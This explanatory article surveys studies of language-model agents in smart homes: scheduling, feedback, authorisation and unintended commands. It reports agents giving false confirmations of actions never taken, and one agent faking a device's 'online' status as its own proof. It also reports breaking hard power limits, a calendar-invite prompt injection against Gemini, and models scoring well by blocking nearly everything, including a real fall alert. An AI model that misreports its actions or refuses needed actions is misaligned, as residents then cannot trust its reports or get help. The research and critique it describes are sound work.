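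Refusal matters most when a request sounds reasonable but conflicts with a limit. On ordinary days, when the models in the energy study called the scheduling tools through a structured interface, four of the five scheduled every appliance in every run, and the fifth, Meta's Llama 3.3, did so in 97% of runs. GPT-4o-mini found the cheapest schedule every time. Jonah and colleagues then added deadlines, power limits, conflicting instructions and requests that no schedule could satisfy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept to the conditions in 92% of these cases, GPT-4o-mini in 65% and Llama 3.3 in 50%.

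One condition limited the home to 9 kilowatts. The car charger draws 7.4 kilowatts and the washing machine 2, so running them together exceeds the limit. GPT-4o-mini broke this limit in every run, even after being instructed in the prompt that hard limits came before cost. Breaking the conditions made these schedules cheaper than any permitted schedule, so a comparison of electricity bills would have made them look excellent.

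When no valid schedule existed, the right action was to report that. Alibaba's Qwen-3 invented a schedule in seven of these runs and Llama 3.3 in six, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. These two stronger models failed in a different case, which had a deadline of 6:30 and no spare time. Both stated the deadline correctly but submitted a start time half an hour too late. A resident who read only the explanation would have thought the schedule was right.

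Doing too little can also cause harm. In the power-cut experiment, an agent running OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was warned four hours ahead but replied that nothing was wrong or needed fixing. In another run, the same model switched off a refrigerator labelled as critical. In both cases the agent had information that should have led to a different decision. None of these tests covers speech that a microphone picks up by accident, when the system should also do nothing.

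### Open and closed loops

A heater on a timer runs for an hour whether the room is cold or warm. This is open-loop control, whereas a thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature. Vaccarella, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Adaptive Computing Across the Continuum*, apply this distinction to language models that manage cloud servers and other networked computers. They ask whether any result from the real system reaches the model after an action, and by what route. They distinguish four possibilities, which also fit a home:

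- No feedback: the model sends a command to the heater and receives nothing afterwards.
- Feedback from the platform: the hub passes the heater's status or error message to the model. SAGE works this way when a rejected command appears in its next prompt.
- Feedback from the agent that did the work: in LLMind 2.0, the device's own agent reports to the coordinator.
- Feedback from a separate evaluator: a component that carried out none of the work collects the evidence and reports the result.

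The last two routes differ in who judges the work. An agent that has just tried to start the heater may wrongly report success. A separate evaluator avoids this problem but still depends on the heater's sensors.

Vaccarella and colleagues don't count a simulation before the action as feedback, because nothing has happened yet in the real system. By that definition, IoTGPT's trial runs on simulated devices aren't feedback, though they may still improve the plan. *Physically Constrained Agentic AI for Energy Scheduling* (2026) shows how large the improvement can be. None of 54 first attempts at a whole-home energy schedule passed all the checks on appliances, temperature and total power. In a later test, software reported the errors to the model and let it revise the plan over several rounds, and all six schedules passed. The six came from two models, and each model produced the same schedule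 three times, so the result rests on only two different schedules. One of them cost 18.6% more than the cheapest valid schedule. The checks can show that a plan is possible, but they can't rule out a failure during operation, such as a heat pump that doesn't start.

Even real feedback from a device may not show whether the resident got what they wanted. A heater can report "on" while the room stays cold. Only a thermometer can show that the room is getting warmer, and this may take half an hour, long after the agent has replied to the user and stopped. The system would have to check the temperature again later.

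### Reports of actions that never happened

A system can also report success without sending a command. Jonah and colleagues compared two ways for a model to call tools. With a structured interface, the model returns the tool's name and values in a form that software can use directly. With a text interface, the software has to extract them from ordinary text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in only half of its runs with the text interface. Most of the failures occurred when it had to schedule just one appliance, and in 89% of those it called no tool but still wrote a fluent confirmation that the appliance was scheduled.

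Something similar seems to have happened to users of Google's assistant in September 2026. *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (McNeal, 2026) describes reports from dozens of people whose Pixel, Galaxy or OnePlus watches run Google's software. They asked Gemini to control lights, air conditioning or a vacuum cleaner, and it said that it had done so, but nothing happened. Gemini apparently still worked through phones and speakers, and so did the Google Home app on the watch, which suggests a fault in the link between Gemini on the watch and the home.

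The complaints began around the time of an update that gave Gemini for Home more voice commands, but McNeal's *Android Authority* article doesn't establish that the update caused the fault. The complaints also don't give a failure rate, because people whose watches worked had little reason to post. The New York Times reviewer's trouble with Alexa+ doesn't give one either, because it came from one household. Such reports can show that a fault exists and how it appears to users, but not which assistant is more reliable.

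A false confirmation is worse than an error message because it gives the user no reason to check. Someone in bed who is wrongly told that the heater is off will go to sleep, but if told that it didn't respond, they can get up and look.

An agent can also create false evidence for itself. After one simulated power cut, a smart plug for a television didn't reconnect. GPT-5-mini sent a message that changed the plug's status in Home Assistant to "online", then took that status as proof that the plug was working. The feedback it got from the platform was only its own message. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez warn about the same behaviour with medical devices and security cameras, where other automations rely on the status. The hub could prevent this by accepting status messages about a device only from the device itself.

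Other agents relied on their own notes. After power returned, gpt-oss-120b left the car charger off because its earlier report described this as the normal state. It could have searched the device history, which was a better source. A wrong note can therefore lead to a wrong action even if every sensor in the home works.

The main scores in these tests don't distinguish between admitting a failure and falsely claiming success. When a task in *SMH-Bench* requires a change to a device, the score depends on the final state of the home, not on the agent's reply. An agent that fails to lock a door and says "Done" gets the same score as one that fails to lock it and reports the problem.

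Researchers could count the failures a system reports separately from those it confirms as successes without building a new simulator, since they already record both the device states and the reply. Suppose one system locks the door 94% of the time and always says "Done", so 6% of its confirmations are false. Another succeeds only 90% of the time but reports every failure. The first would rank higher in a test like *SMH-Bench*, but the second is safer for someone who can get up and lock the door themselves.

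## Who may authorise an action in the home?

A home can carry out a command without error and still do something its residents never allowed. Suppose a dinner guest says "open the garage" to the kitchen speaker. The door opens, its sensor reports that it is open, and the assistant correctly says so. *SMH-Bench* would count this as a success because the device ended up in the state the guest asked for.

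### A guest with the owner's credentials

Credentials are the data with which a program proves which account it is acting for. The assistant in the kitchen received them when the owner linked the account for the garage door. When the guest speaks, the command goes through four steps:

1. The assistant turns the guest's words into a command for the garage door.
2. It attaches the owner's credentials.
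3. The door maker's server checks the credentials and finds them valid.
4. The server tells the motor to open the door.

The check in step 3 confirms that the assistant may operate this door for the owner's account, but no step checks whether the guest may ask it to. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses authority it got from one person to act for another who lacks that authority. The guest can cause this without a password, technical skill or bad intentions.

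What the assistant's credentials allow is a technical matter, settled when someone links an account. Whose word entitles the assistant to use them is a matter for the household, and the two often have different answers:

| Person | Can they make the assistant act? | Should they be able to? |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner guest in the kitchen | Yes, through the owner's credentials | For the lights, usually. For the garage, only if a resident agrees |
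| Tenant whose landlord holds the account | Only as far as the landlord's settings allow | Yes, for the heating and locks of their own home |
| Former partner who has moved out but kept the login | Yes, from anywhere | No |

Permission can also be narrower than a yes or no for each person. If the owner calls to a guest from the next room, "just ask it to open the garage", the guest is authorised to do that one thing that evening, but the assistant has no record of it. A complete permission would work like a function, allow(person, action, device, circumstances), that returns yes or no. Credentials usually cover the action and the device, but not whether a guest is borrowing them or whether the owner is at home.

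### Why a line in a prompt is not a permission

LLMind relies mainly on two measures to decide which tasks it carries out. Its prompt forbids tasks outside the instructions of Eason, the employer. Software also looks for a "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply to determine whether a message contains a task.

Neither measure would stop the guest. The yes-or-no exchange separates tasks from conversation, and "open the garage" is a task, so the answer is "Yes" whoever sent it. The prompt line limits the model to tasks that someone has given, which helps if the model tends to add extra ones. But the prompt describes only one employer, and Cui and colleagues describe no step that compares the sender with a list of people who may give instructions. Requests arrive through WeChat, so a guest who picked up Eason's unlocked phone could send one, and the model would treat it as Eason's.

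Adding "obey only Eason" to the prompt doesn't enforce a permission. A language model produces its reply from all the text it receives, including both the rule and the guest's message. The rule makes a forbidden command less likely, but it can't block the command once the model has written it. Suppose the rule works 99% of the time. If visitors make two improper requests a week, about one a year will succeed (104 × 0.01 ≈ 1). If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, a visitor who tries 50 wordings of the same request has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A permission check in ordinary code would refuse all 50 for the same reason.

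Such rules can fail much more often than that, as GPT-4o-mini's repeated breaches of the power limit in Jonah and colleagues' energy tests show.

Cui and colleagues leave it to device makers to prevent unauthorised access when they open their devices to remote control. A maker can stop strangers on the internet from opening the garage door, but it can't tell Eason's requests from his guest's, because both reach the door through the same coordinator. To do that, the maker would need information that only the household's own system could collect.

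LLMind has a module that recognises faces, but in the party demonstration its script used the names only for a report. To use the names to decide who has permission, the system would have to match a face in the room to the person who sent a message, and a text message doesn't reveal which face belongs to its sender. Cui and colleagues also call for separate user profiles, but the profiles are meant to tailor replies to each person's preferences.

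### Google: one decision for the whole household

Commercial systems have to serve people who never agreed to a prompt or opened an account. Gemini for Home is Google's present assistant for speakers and displays. According to Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features*, a single opt-in makes Gemini available to everyone in the home and on all eligible devices, including those added later. The home can't go back to the older Google Assistant after the change, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*.

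This openness suits lights, since few people would want a visitor to need an account before turning on the bathroom light. Google describes the assistant as built for the entire household, unlike the personal Gemini app on a phone. Deciding who may control doors is harder, and Google has changed its approach several times.

According to Chrome Unboxed, Google's earlier rules for device makers required a second check on the user for any device that unlocks a door, though makers could let customers turn the check off after a warning. Google set stricter limits when it connected its Gemini phone app to the home in 2024. *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android* (Willison, 2024) quotes Google's notice that the app couldn't perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors. Google also told people to use the controls only for convenience, and not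 for anything that could cause injury if it failed to start or stop.

That list comes from an early version of the app. When the feature left its trial stage, Google gave unlocking a door as its example of a blocked action. Tom's Guide's *Gemini for Google Home is out of beta* reported that Gemini also couldn't complete any action that needs a PIN. Droid Life's *Now Everyone Can Control Smart Home Devices With Gemini App* reported that people could operate "non-sensitive" devices, such as lights, from the phone's lock screen. Google was sorting devices by risk and required less proof of identity to control a lamp than a door.

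Google's guide to Gemini for Home lists smart home controls among the basic features for speakers and gives no separate rule for locks. But the lock maker Nuki tells customers that Google Home currently neither locks nor unlocks doors by voice, because of the switch to Gemini and a limitation with actions that require a PIN. If so, the restriction also reduces safety, because a resident already in bed can't ask the speaker to lock the front door, even though locking it would let nobody in.

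The restriction also depends on which assistant receives the request. In the Google forum thread *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a company specialist told the user ElPell that Gemini doesn't open doors or garage doors. The specialist suggested switching ElPell's watch back to Google Assistant, which could still open them. The restriction therefore didn't make the garage door any safer, because another program with the owner's credentials could still open it.

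By late 2026, a Google household could therefore meet a different rule for each way of reaching the lock:

| Route to the lock | What the route establishes about the person | Can it unlock the door? |
|---|---|---|
| Older Google Assistant, by voice | That they know a PIN, if the lock requires one | Yes |
| Gemini for Home, by voice | Google names no check for locks | No, according to Nuki |
| Google Home app | That they can use a phone with access to the home, and know a passcode if the lock asks for one | Yes |
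| Outside AI agent | That the account holder connected the agent | No |
| Digital key on a phone | That they have the phone | Yes, on compatible locks |

The digital key is the newest of these. *From easier entry to smarter savings, here's what's new in Google Home* (Alexander, 2026) presents keyless entry as part of Google's November update, and *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that keys in Google Wallet were reaching compatible locks as a public trial. The key ties permission to a particular phone, so a guest's voice does not affect it, though a thief with the unlocked phone may be a bigger concern.

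### What a PIN proves

Two makers describe a spoken PIN differently. Homey's *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant* claims that a PIN ensures "only authorized users" can control locks, alarms and garage doors by voice. Wyze, which makes a smart lock, says that anyone speaking to a Google Home device can unlock the door with the PIN, and that the PIN is meant to prevent accidental locking or unlocking.

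Wyze's description is more accurate. Homey uses one four-digit PIN for all the devices that the owner selects, and everyone shares it. When a resident says the PIN aloud, any guest within earshot can learn it. The system can't tell who spoke it, and the owner can't withdraw it from one person without changing it for everybody.

Door keypad codes can be much more precise. In the Google Home app, a household can create a labelled passcode for each guest, set a schedule for it and remove it without affecting anyone else. A cleaner's code might work only on a particular date. Without a schedule, a guest's code works at all times until someone deletes it, so a weekend visitor could still open the door months later.

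The app can also save a resident's passcode on their phone so that one tap unlocks the door. This is convenient for someone carrying shopping, but it means that anyone who has the phone open can unlock the door without knowing the passcode.

### Voices, cameras and children

An assistant that recognises voices could treat a guest and the owner differently without asking for a spoken passcode. Google's Voice Match does this for some purposes. If a household pays for the ability to search its camera history, its managers can limit searches to people whose voices the system recognises or allow everyone to search, including guests and children.

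Gemini for Home filters sensitive topics out of its answers to guests by default, and always does so for children whose voices it recognises. Google's guide doesn't describe these filters as also limiting which devices a voice can operate. A child who can't get an answer about a violent film might therefore still be able to turn on a heater, which is probably the greater danger for a toddler.

Some limits depend on a person's account rather than their voice. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* reports on a 2026 feature that lets a resident describe an event, such as a package delivery, and choose what should happen when a camera detects it. According to the article, Google excludes children's accounts from this feature.

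So a courier can set off an action without asking for anything or knowing that the rule exists. The resident gave standing approval by writing the rule, and the courier only triggers it. That seems fine if the rule turns on a porch light, but if it opens the garage, anyone carrying a cardboard box could get in. Google warns people not to use such triggers for safety or security, and notes that they may take a minute or so to work.

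### Connecting an outside agent

In September 2026 Google also began to let agents from other companies control its customers' homes through a service called Home MCP. The service uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a language model to tools and data. It can reach all the devices and the event history in a household's Google Home account. It began as a trial for subscribers to Google's most expensive home plan in the United States, and setup involved creating a project in Google's cloud service.

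Before an outside agent can connect, the account holder has to sign in and approve it. Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move* describes this as a login through OAuth, which lets a person give a program access to an account without sharing the password. Even with the account holder's approval, Google blocks outside agents from unlocking smart locks, opening garage doors or disarming alarms.

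The dinner guest can't get around this block with a cleverly worded request, because the model doesn't determine whether the block applies. But the three named actions all concern intruders, and Tom's Guide mentions no equivalent block for ovens or heaters, which can start fires. Google warns that a connected agent can cause "unexpected or even undesired behavior", according to Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude*.

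Keverenge reports that by November agents could also create and change household automations, which run later, perhaps without the agent. If Google checks only the commands that an agent sends directly, an agent that can't open the garage might write a rule that opens it at six every evening. Neither article establishes whether the block covers such rules. It would have to cover them to be effective, because a rule can open the door just as a direct command can.

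Google's *Data security and privacy on linked third-party app* also describes a broader scheme for ordinary apps, in which device types have risk levels that guide what an app may request. A holiday rental app has a good reason to request access to locks, while a film-streaming app doesn't. The scheme is based on the app's purpose and doesn't address which person is using the app.

### Home Assistant: the owner chooses the limits

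Home Assistant, the open-source hub, leaves more of these choices to the owner, including whether to keep AI away from critical equipment. The main control is a list of devices, called exposed entities, that the voice assistant may see and operate. If the owner leaves the oven off the list, the model has no tool for turning it on.

The list of devices the model may control is a real permission, because code enforces it, but it applies to the model and not to the person speaking. Both the guest and the owner can turn on the oven by voice if it is on the list, and neither can if it isn't. The owner can therefore make the system safer only by giving up the convenience of controlling some devices by voice.

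Outside agents can get much wider access than the voice assistant. Home Assistant groups their tools into sets. One set, "Device control", has the same tools and the same list of exposed devices as the voice assistant. Another, "Home Assistant", lets an agent read every device, log and history and "perform any action". The main connection address offers all the sets by default, including any added later, and requires an administrator's account.

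An owner who wants to give the agent less access can turn off the option that exposes everything and select only the "Device control" set. A read-only option, off by default, affects only the main address. Each set also has its own address, which is never read-only. If an owner turns on read-only but gives the agent the separate address for "Device control", the agent can still switch things on and off.

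The administrator's login shows who connected the agent, but not who is typing to it a month later. If a flatmate uses the owner's open ChatGPT session, the commands still run with the owner's access. Claude shows a permission prompt before it calls a tool, but the flatmate can approve that too. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez faced a similar choice about access when they bypassed the restricted interface in their test home.

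Google and Home Assistant have made opposite trade-offs. Google's block protects customers who never open the settings, but it also stops a resident with a disability from having a chosen agent unlock the door. Home Assistant can allow this, but it can also leave a careless owner poorly protected. A default block that users could lift only through a deliberate, narrow choice would suit both kinds of user better than either existing arrangement.

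### Amazon and Apple

Amazon and Apple also treat doors differently from lamps. Alexa's voice unlocking is off until the customer turns it on and sets a PIN. The PIN has the weakness that Wyze describes, since it shows that the speaker knows the code but not who is speaking.

Apple relies more on named people. In its Home app, the owner invites others by their Apple accounts and can decide whether each of them may control the home from elsewhere. In 2024 Apple added guest access, which lets owners allow visitors to operate locks, garage doors and alarm systems at chosen times. This comes close to the complete permission that the dinner guest lacked, because it records a person, some devices and a time. It works best when the guest uses their own phone. A smart speaker in a shared room still has to match a voice to someone on the list.

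### What people want to allow

Most of these products grant permission for a whole device or for every device in the home. Weijia He, Maximilian Golla and colleagues (2018) argued in *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things* that permission should instead be granted for each capability, meaning each thing a device can do. For example, a parent might allow a child to play music on a speaker but not to order goods with it.

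The researchers surveyed 425 people online. Each participant considered one of 22 capabilities and decided whether each of six kinds of people should be able to use it always, sometimes or never. The six were a spouse, a teenager, a younger child, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour.

Participants' answers differed sharply between capabilities of the same device, and also depended on their relationship to the person using it. When they chose "sometimes", the conditions included the time of day and where the person was. The researchers used the answers to propose default rules, such as letting anyone at home adjust the lights and letting nobody delete device logs.

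These results support a permission function with all four parts, since a rule based only on the device or only on the person would get many cases wrong. They are weaker evidence about what is fair, because participants imagined themselves as the owner deciding for other people. Their answers show what an owner would allow a babysitter to do, but not what a babysitter needs. Participants also weren't living with the devices, and a rule that seems sensible in a questionnaire may be a nuisance in daily use.

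Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner interviewed 18 people from shared smart homes for *Who's In Control?* (2019) and sent them short questions during daily life. The person who installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and repairing them. Installing a device also usually makes someone its account holder, so a resident may end up in charge of everyone's heating because they enjoy setting up devices.

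Participants expressed few privacy concerns about the people they lived with. Geeng and Roesner note that this may reflect their sample, which consisted mainly of the people who had brought the devices home and underrepresented those with the least control over them.

Language models make it harder to enforce permissions by capability. In a conventional app, a babysitter presses a button for one capability, and the app can check whether she is allowed to use it. If she instead asks a language model to "get the house ready for bedtime", the request may involve the lights, the heating, the front door and a camera in the nursery. The system would have to check each resulting command against her permissions and tell her which ones it left out, because she may otherwise assume that the front door is locked.

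### Children, visitors, carers and tenants

Age alone is a poor basis for a child's permissions. A ten-year-old shouldn't turn on the oven while alone in the house, but should be able to turn it off. The same child may need to unlock the front door from the inside during a fire. These rules require separate permissions for turning the oven on and off, and for unlocking the door from inside and outside, instead of a single permission for each device.

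Visitors mainly need to control things that affect their own comfort, such as the light in the guest room. Their permissions should normally end when they leave. The hub can't always detect their departure, especially if they never had an account, so setting an end date at the start is more dependable than relying on someone to remember to revoke access.

A carer who comes twice a day needs more access than a visitor, and needs it for months or years. Google's lock settings don't suit this case well. Suppose a carer should be able to enter between eight and ten, raise the heating and turn on the lights, but has no reason to search the camera history. A guest passcode would only open the chosen lock. Making her a home member would let her use the locks and other devices, but might also let her search the camera history. If the family adds her as a member to save trouble, the person she cares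 for may lose privacy without having been consulted.

In a rented home, the person who controls the account may not be the person who lives there. A landlord who supplies a smart lock and thermostat may keep the account to save work between tenancies. He could then see when the tenant comes and goes, or limit the heating, without entering the building. Owning the devices doesn't give him a good claim to operate them day to day, because the tenant has to live with the results. The simplest arrangement is to transfer the account when the tenancy starts, as with the keys, and reset it at the end, though the law may require more.

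In all these cases, the hub can enforce a permission only if somebody has entered it. Most households will never fill in a table of people, capabilities and times, so default rules like those He and colleagues proposed would determine more permissions than the household's own settings.

### When the account holder is the danger

Stronger authentication would stop the dinner guest, but not a person who uses their own valid account to control somebody they live with or used to live with.

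In 2018 Nellie Bowles of The New York Times described such cases in *Thermostats, Locks and Lights: Digital Tools of Domestic Abuse*, based on more than 30 interviews with victims and people who help them. The devices were working as their makers intended when one woman's air conditioner switched off without her touching it, another woman's front door code changed every day, and a third kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there.

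Ordinary security measures miss abuse by people who already have access to a system. For *A Stalker's Paradise*, Diana Freed and colleagues (2018) studied 89 people, both survivors of abuse and professionals who support them. Many of the attacks needed no technical skill because the abuser was an authenticated user working through the normal screens and menus. A system that verifies passwords, recognises voices and blocks strangers would treat this person as a trusted user.

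Some useful features of current products could also help someone monitor a partner. Google lets a household choose whose use of a lock triggers a notification, which can tell a parent that a child is home from school but can also help someone track a partner. Google also warns that when a family member leaves the home in the app, their activity history may stay available to other members for up to 60 days. Someone who has fled a partner could therefore leave behind a record of the nights she went out.

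A language model makes it easier to watch other people in the home. With Gemini for Home, an account holder with the right subscription can ask "What happened in my home today?" and get a spoken summary instead of searching a day of camera recordings by hand. An outside agent could compare activity from the door, the lights and the cameras over several weeks, and the person watching wouldn't need to know which device held the information.

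Voice recognition could make matters worse. If only the account holder may change the thermostat and the system recognises voices reliably, a partner without permission can't warm the room by asking, though she might have managed it on an insecure system. Better authentication protects whoever wrote the permissions, so it helps victims only if they had some part in writing them.

Remedies have to work without the account holder's cooperation. The system could show every resident who has access to the home and which commands came from outside it. Heating, lights and doors could keep manual controls that override the software. Residents could also be able to revoke the access of anyone who has moved out, even the account holder.

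A former partner who suddenly loses access will know that somebody removed him, and may retaliate. An abuser could also use a removal process to lock out the victim by claiming to be the one who still lives there. Software can't tell from two conflicting claims who the rightful resident is, and a support worker at Google or Amazon would struggle too. Manual controls avoid this problem because they work for anyone in the room, so the company doesn't have to decide between two people.

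### Owner control or a say for everyone affected

One argument for giving the owner control is that the owner bought the devices, pays the energy bill, and may be held responsible for a flood or a fire. Having one person in charge also makes the system predictable. If everyone could change every permission, a teenager could remove the limit on the oven, and two flatmates could keep undoing each other's heating rules. A guest who stays for an evening also has a weak claim to change the home's settings.

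Someone also needs the authority to update software, replace broken devices and remove old passcodes. Otherwise, a weekend visitor's code may never be deleted.

The opposing argument starts with the people an action affects. A locked door can confine or exclude them, a camera can record them, and the heating can affect their sleep. Even if the owner paid for the thermostat, the others in the home feel the cold too. Geeng and Roesner's study suggests that the account often belongs to the person who set up the devices, which is a poor reason to give that person the final say over other adults.

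Setting permissions by action gives everyone a say without requiring a vote each time, and it removes much of the disagreement. The account holder can manage updates and decide which outside agents connect, while anyone in a room can control its lights. Some rights would belong to every resident whatever the owner wants, such as unlocking the door from the inside and knowing that a bedroom camera is on.

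Decisions shared between adults remain difficult because doing nothing is also a choice. If two flatmates can't agree on the heating and either can veto a change, the temperature stays as it is, which favours whoever set it first. Ada kept her faster internet connection over Eason in the same way. A rule could alternate between their preferences or use a middle temperature, but a middle temperature could still harm a flatmate with a medical condition that makes the cold dangerous. The software would need information about the condition, which the flatmate may not want to share with the software or the person who can read its history.

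## How does the system know that someone asked, and when should it check?

The system has to establish that someone has made a request before it can check who made it. Suppose a household has agreed who may open the garage, and the living room speaker picks up a film character saying "open the garage". The list of permitted people doesn't help, because nobody in the house has asked for anything.

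### Words that nobody meant as a command

A smart home system often encounters instructions that its users did not give it. Television characters give each other orders. A resident asks her partner, not the system, to turn down the heating before they leave. A camera may capture an on-screen recipe that includes "preheat the oven to 200°C". An assistant that summarises email also processes messages from strangers, some of which contain instructions.

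A wake word filters out most ordinary talk, but a phrase on television can sound enough like the wake word to start the assistant. The speech recogniser then produces a clean sentence with nothing to show that it came from the television. Some systems therefore add a second check on whether the speaker was addressing the device. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) describes one such check, whose false-trigger rate rises from 2.1% to 7.8% when a television is on. Its most common mistakes involve characters asking each other questions, because their tone resembles the one people use with a device.

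*Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) describes a test at Samsung of a later check, one that runs after the assistant has woken and converted the speech to text. The test used 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant, 1,309 of which human labellers had marked as unintentional. A language model judged each one from its sound, its wording and what the device was doing at the time. The system ignored the speech if the model was at least 90% confident that the interaction was unintentional.

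At that limit, the model stopped 25% of the unintentional activations. It also ignored 11% of genuine requests made in difficult conditions, such as background noise. Lowering the limit to 85% stopped 55% of the unintentional activations, but the system then ignored 21% of those genuine requests.

The team then added a layer that learns from what people do next. It treats a "stop" or an ignored reply as a sign that nobody had asked, and a repeated command as a sign that the system had wrongly ignored a request. With this layer, at the 90% limit, the system stopped more of the unintentional activations (41%) and ignored fewer of the genuine requests (6.5%). The test included some of the interactions the layer had learned from, so the layer would probably do worse in a new home.

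Even with the extra layer, 59% of the unintentional activations got through. The layer also learns from a mistake only after the assistant has acted. That is acceptable for a lamp, which a resident can switch off again, but a garage door opened by mistake may stay open all night if nobody heard it move.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text or sound from a third party as an instruction from its user. This can happen because the model receives the user's request and the third party's words as one body of text and has to infer which parts are instructions. A resident who asks for a summary of her email, for example, wants the model to describe any instructions in the messages, not follow them.

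In 2025 researchers used a calendar invitation to make Gemini operate devices in a home, according to Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025). The researchers had told Google about the problem that February, and Google worked with them on fixes.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes several defences for Gemini. Models scan emails and files for malicious instructions, and Google adds text to the prompt to remind Gemini to keep to the user's task. Gemini must also get the user's confirmation before some risky operations, and Android Authority reports that Google extended this requirement to controlling devices.

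These measures have reduced the problem but not ended it. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that engineers don't "solve" this kind of problem and move on. He counts user confirmation among Google's deterministic defences, which follow fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. A fixed rule can guarantee that the system asks for confirmation, but the result still depends on whether the person reads the request.

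### PromptShield-Home: 17 scenes from a home

An assistant can make the same mistake without an attacker. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell a genuine command from words and images that merely happen to be in the room. The researchers wrote short scenes, and two of them acted the scenes out in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. Each of the 17 scored clips came with a possible action, such as turning off a light or sending an emergency alert, and the model had to carry it out, block it or ask the user.

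In 14 clips, the right decision was not to act. Some showed people talking to each other or to themselves, some had commands on a television or another screen, and one showed a yoga pose that resembled a fall. The other three called for action. Two contained clear commands, and one showed a real fall.

| Method | Acted wrongly (of 14) | Acted rightly (of 3) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always block | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
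| Simple detectors | 14 | 3 | 17.6% |
| Vision model, two prompts | 0 to 1 | 0 | 70.6% to 76.5% |
| Vision model with speech transcripts | 4 | 0 | 58.8% |
| Audio-visual model, three prompts | 0 to 1 | 0 | 5.9% to 17.6% |
| Vote among three answers | 1 | 0 | 70.6% |
| Specialists on addressee, safety and permission | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
| A text model judging between two other models | 1 | 1 | 64.7% |

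The simple detectors react to a wake word, a body position or words on a screen. The researchers noted what such a detector would do in each of the 17 clips, without running one. Every clip contained something that could set a detector off, so they recorded an action for all 17. Real detectors would also miss some cues, so the three correct actions are as uncertain as the 14 mistakes.

The language models, by contrast, often failed to act when they should have. Eight of the nine configurations carried out none of the three required actions, the ninth carried out one, and all nine missed the real fall. (According to the paper's text, all nine carried out none of the required actions, but its results table lists one for the ninth.)

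This failure doesn't show up in the accuracy score because refusing is the right decision in 14 of the 17 clips. A program that always refuses scores 82.4% without examining any of them. The three specialists got the same score by blocking everything, including the alert for the fall. Zhang and colleagues therefore report wrongful actions as a share of the 14 clips and rightful actions as a share of the other three clips.

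Asking the user counted as not acting. The audio-visual model asked in 14 to 17 of the clips, but its questions seem to reflect instability more than a judgement that the scene was unclear. When the researchers repeated one version of this test with five different random settings, the model changed its decision on 16 of the 17 clips.

The paper also gives a score of 94.1% (16 of 17 clips) for a hypothetical system that always chooses correctly between the simple detectors and the vision model when one of them is right. The vision model was right in 13 clips, and the detectors were right in three more, which called for action. In the remaining clip, the vision model asked a question when it should have blocked the action.

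The 94.1% is weak evidence that combining the detectors with the vision model would work. In these clips the detectors always act and the vision model never does, so choosing correctly between them is the same task as deciding whether to act. Scored the same way, an ideal chooser between a program that always acts and one that never acts would get 100%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using a motion sensor to raise the alarm for falls and a model to filter out false alarms. However, six of the nine configurations blocked the alert for the real fall, so they would have cancelled the sensor's alarm if used as filters. Giving the vision model more frames of video didn't help it with the fall either.

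Seventeen clips can't establish how often any of these methods would fail in a home. At 95% confidence, a model that acts correctly in none of three cases could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, and one that takes no wrongful action in 14 cases could still take one in 19% of similar cases. These limits assume that the clips are a random sample of home life, but the researchers wrote them to be difficult. The nine configurations also share a few underlying models and were tested on the same single fall, so their results aren't independent. The test does show that a model can look safe by doing almost nothing, and that a test needs enough genuine requests to reveal this.

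### Clarification and confirmation solve different problems

A system that is unsure can ask for clarification, which helps when a request is real but incomplete. This doesn't help with the film character's "open the garage", which is already a complete request. The system can instead ask for confirmation ("Shall I open the garage door?"), which gives someone in the room the chance to say that nobody asked.

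The answer to a clarifying question isn't permission to act. Suppose a guest says "open the door", the assistant asks which one, and the guest answers "the garage". The assistant now knows which door the guest means, but it still has no evidence that the guest is allowed to open it.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) builds this distinction into a system for customer-service agents. If a customer gives a reason for cancelling an order, the system records the reason but doesn't treat it as approval to cancel. Separate software then presents the exact action and its consequences. The customer's confirmation covers that action once, and any change to the action requires a new confirmation. In a home, confirming "unlock the front door" would not authorise the system to unlock the back door, or to unlock the front door again an hour later.

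Models often fail to ask when a detail is missing. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a model without special instructions asked a question after about 2% of vague requests. Two people who judged a sample of the requests thought at least 96% needed one. The researchers had shown them the complete version of each request, which made the missing details easier to notice, but the gap is very large. The requests weren't about homes, and a home assistant's prompt can tell the model to ask about missing details, as the prompt in *SMH-Bench* does.

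### Acting, asking or rejecting

*Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* proposes a two-stage method for choosing between these responses. It uses the term "Reliability Gap" for the mismatch between a language model, whose output can vary, and a device, which carries out any valid command it receives.

In the first stage, a model compares the whole request with a current list of rooms, devices and settings. It classifies the request as valid, invalid or mixed. If the request names only devices that the home doesn't have, the system rejects it immediately.

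In the second stage, the model writes the commands for the remaining requests, and ordinary code checks each one in three steps:

1. Does the room exist?
2. Is the device in that room?
3. Does the device have the requested function?

A command passes only if all three results, V_R, V_D and V_C, are true (V_R ∧ V_D ∧ V_C). Suppose one request covers the front-door lock, the bedroom reading lamp and a kitchen dehumidifier that doesn't exist. The code removes the dehumidifier command, and the system carries out the other two and tells the resident which one failed.

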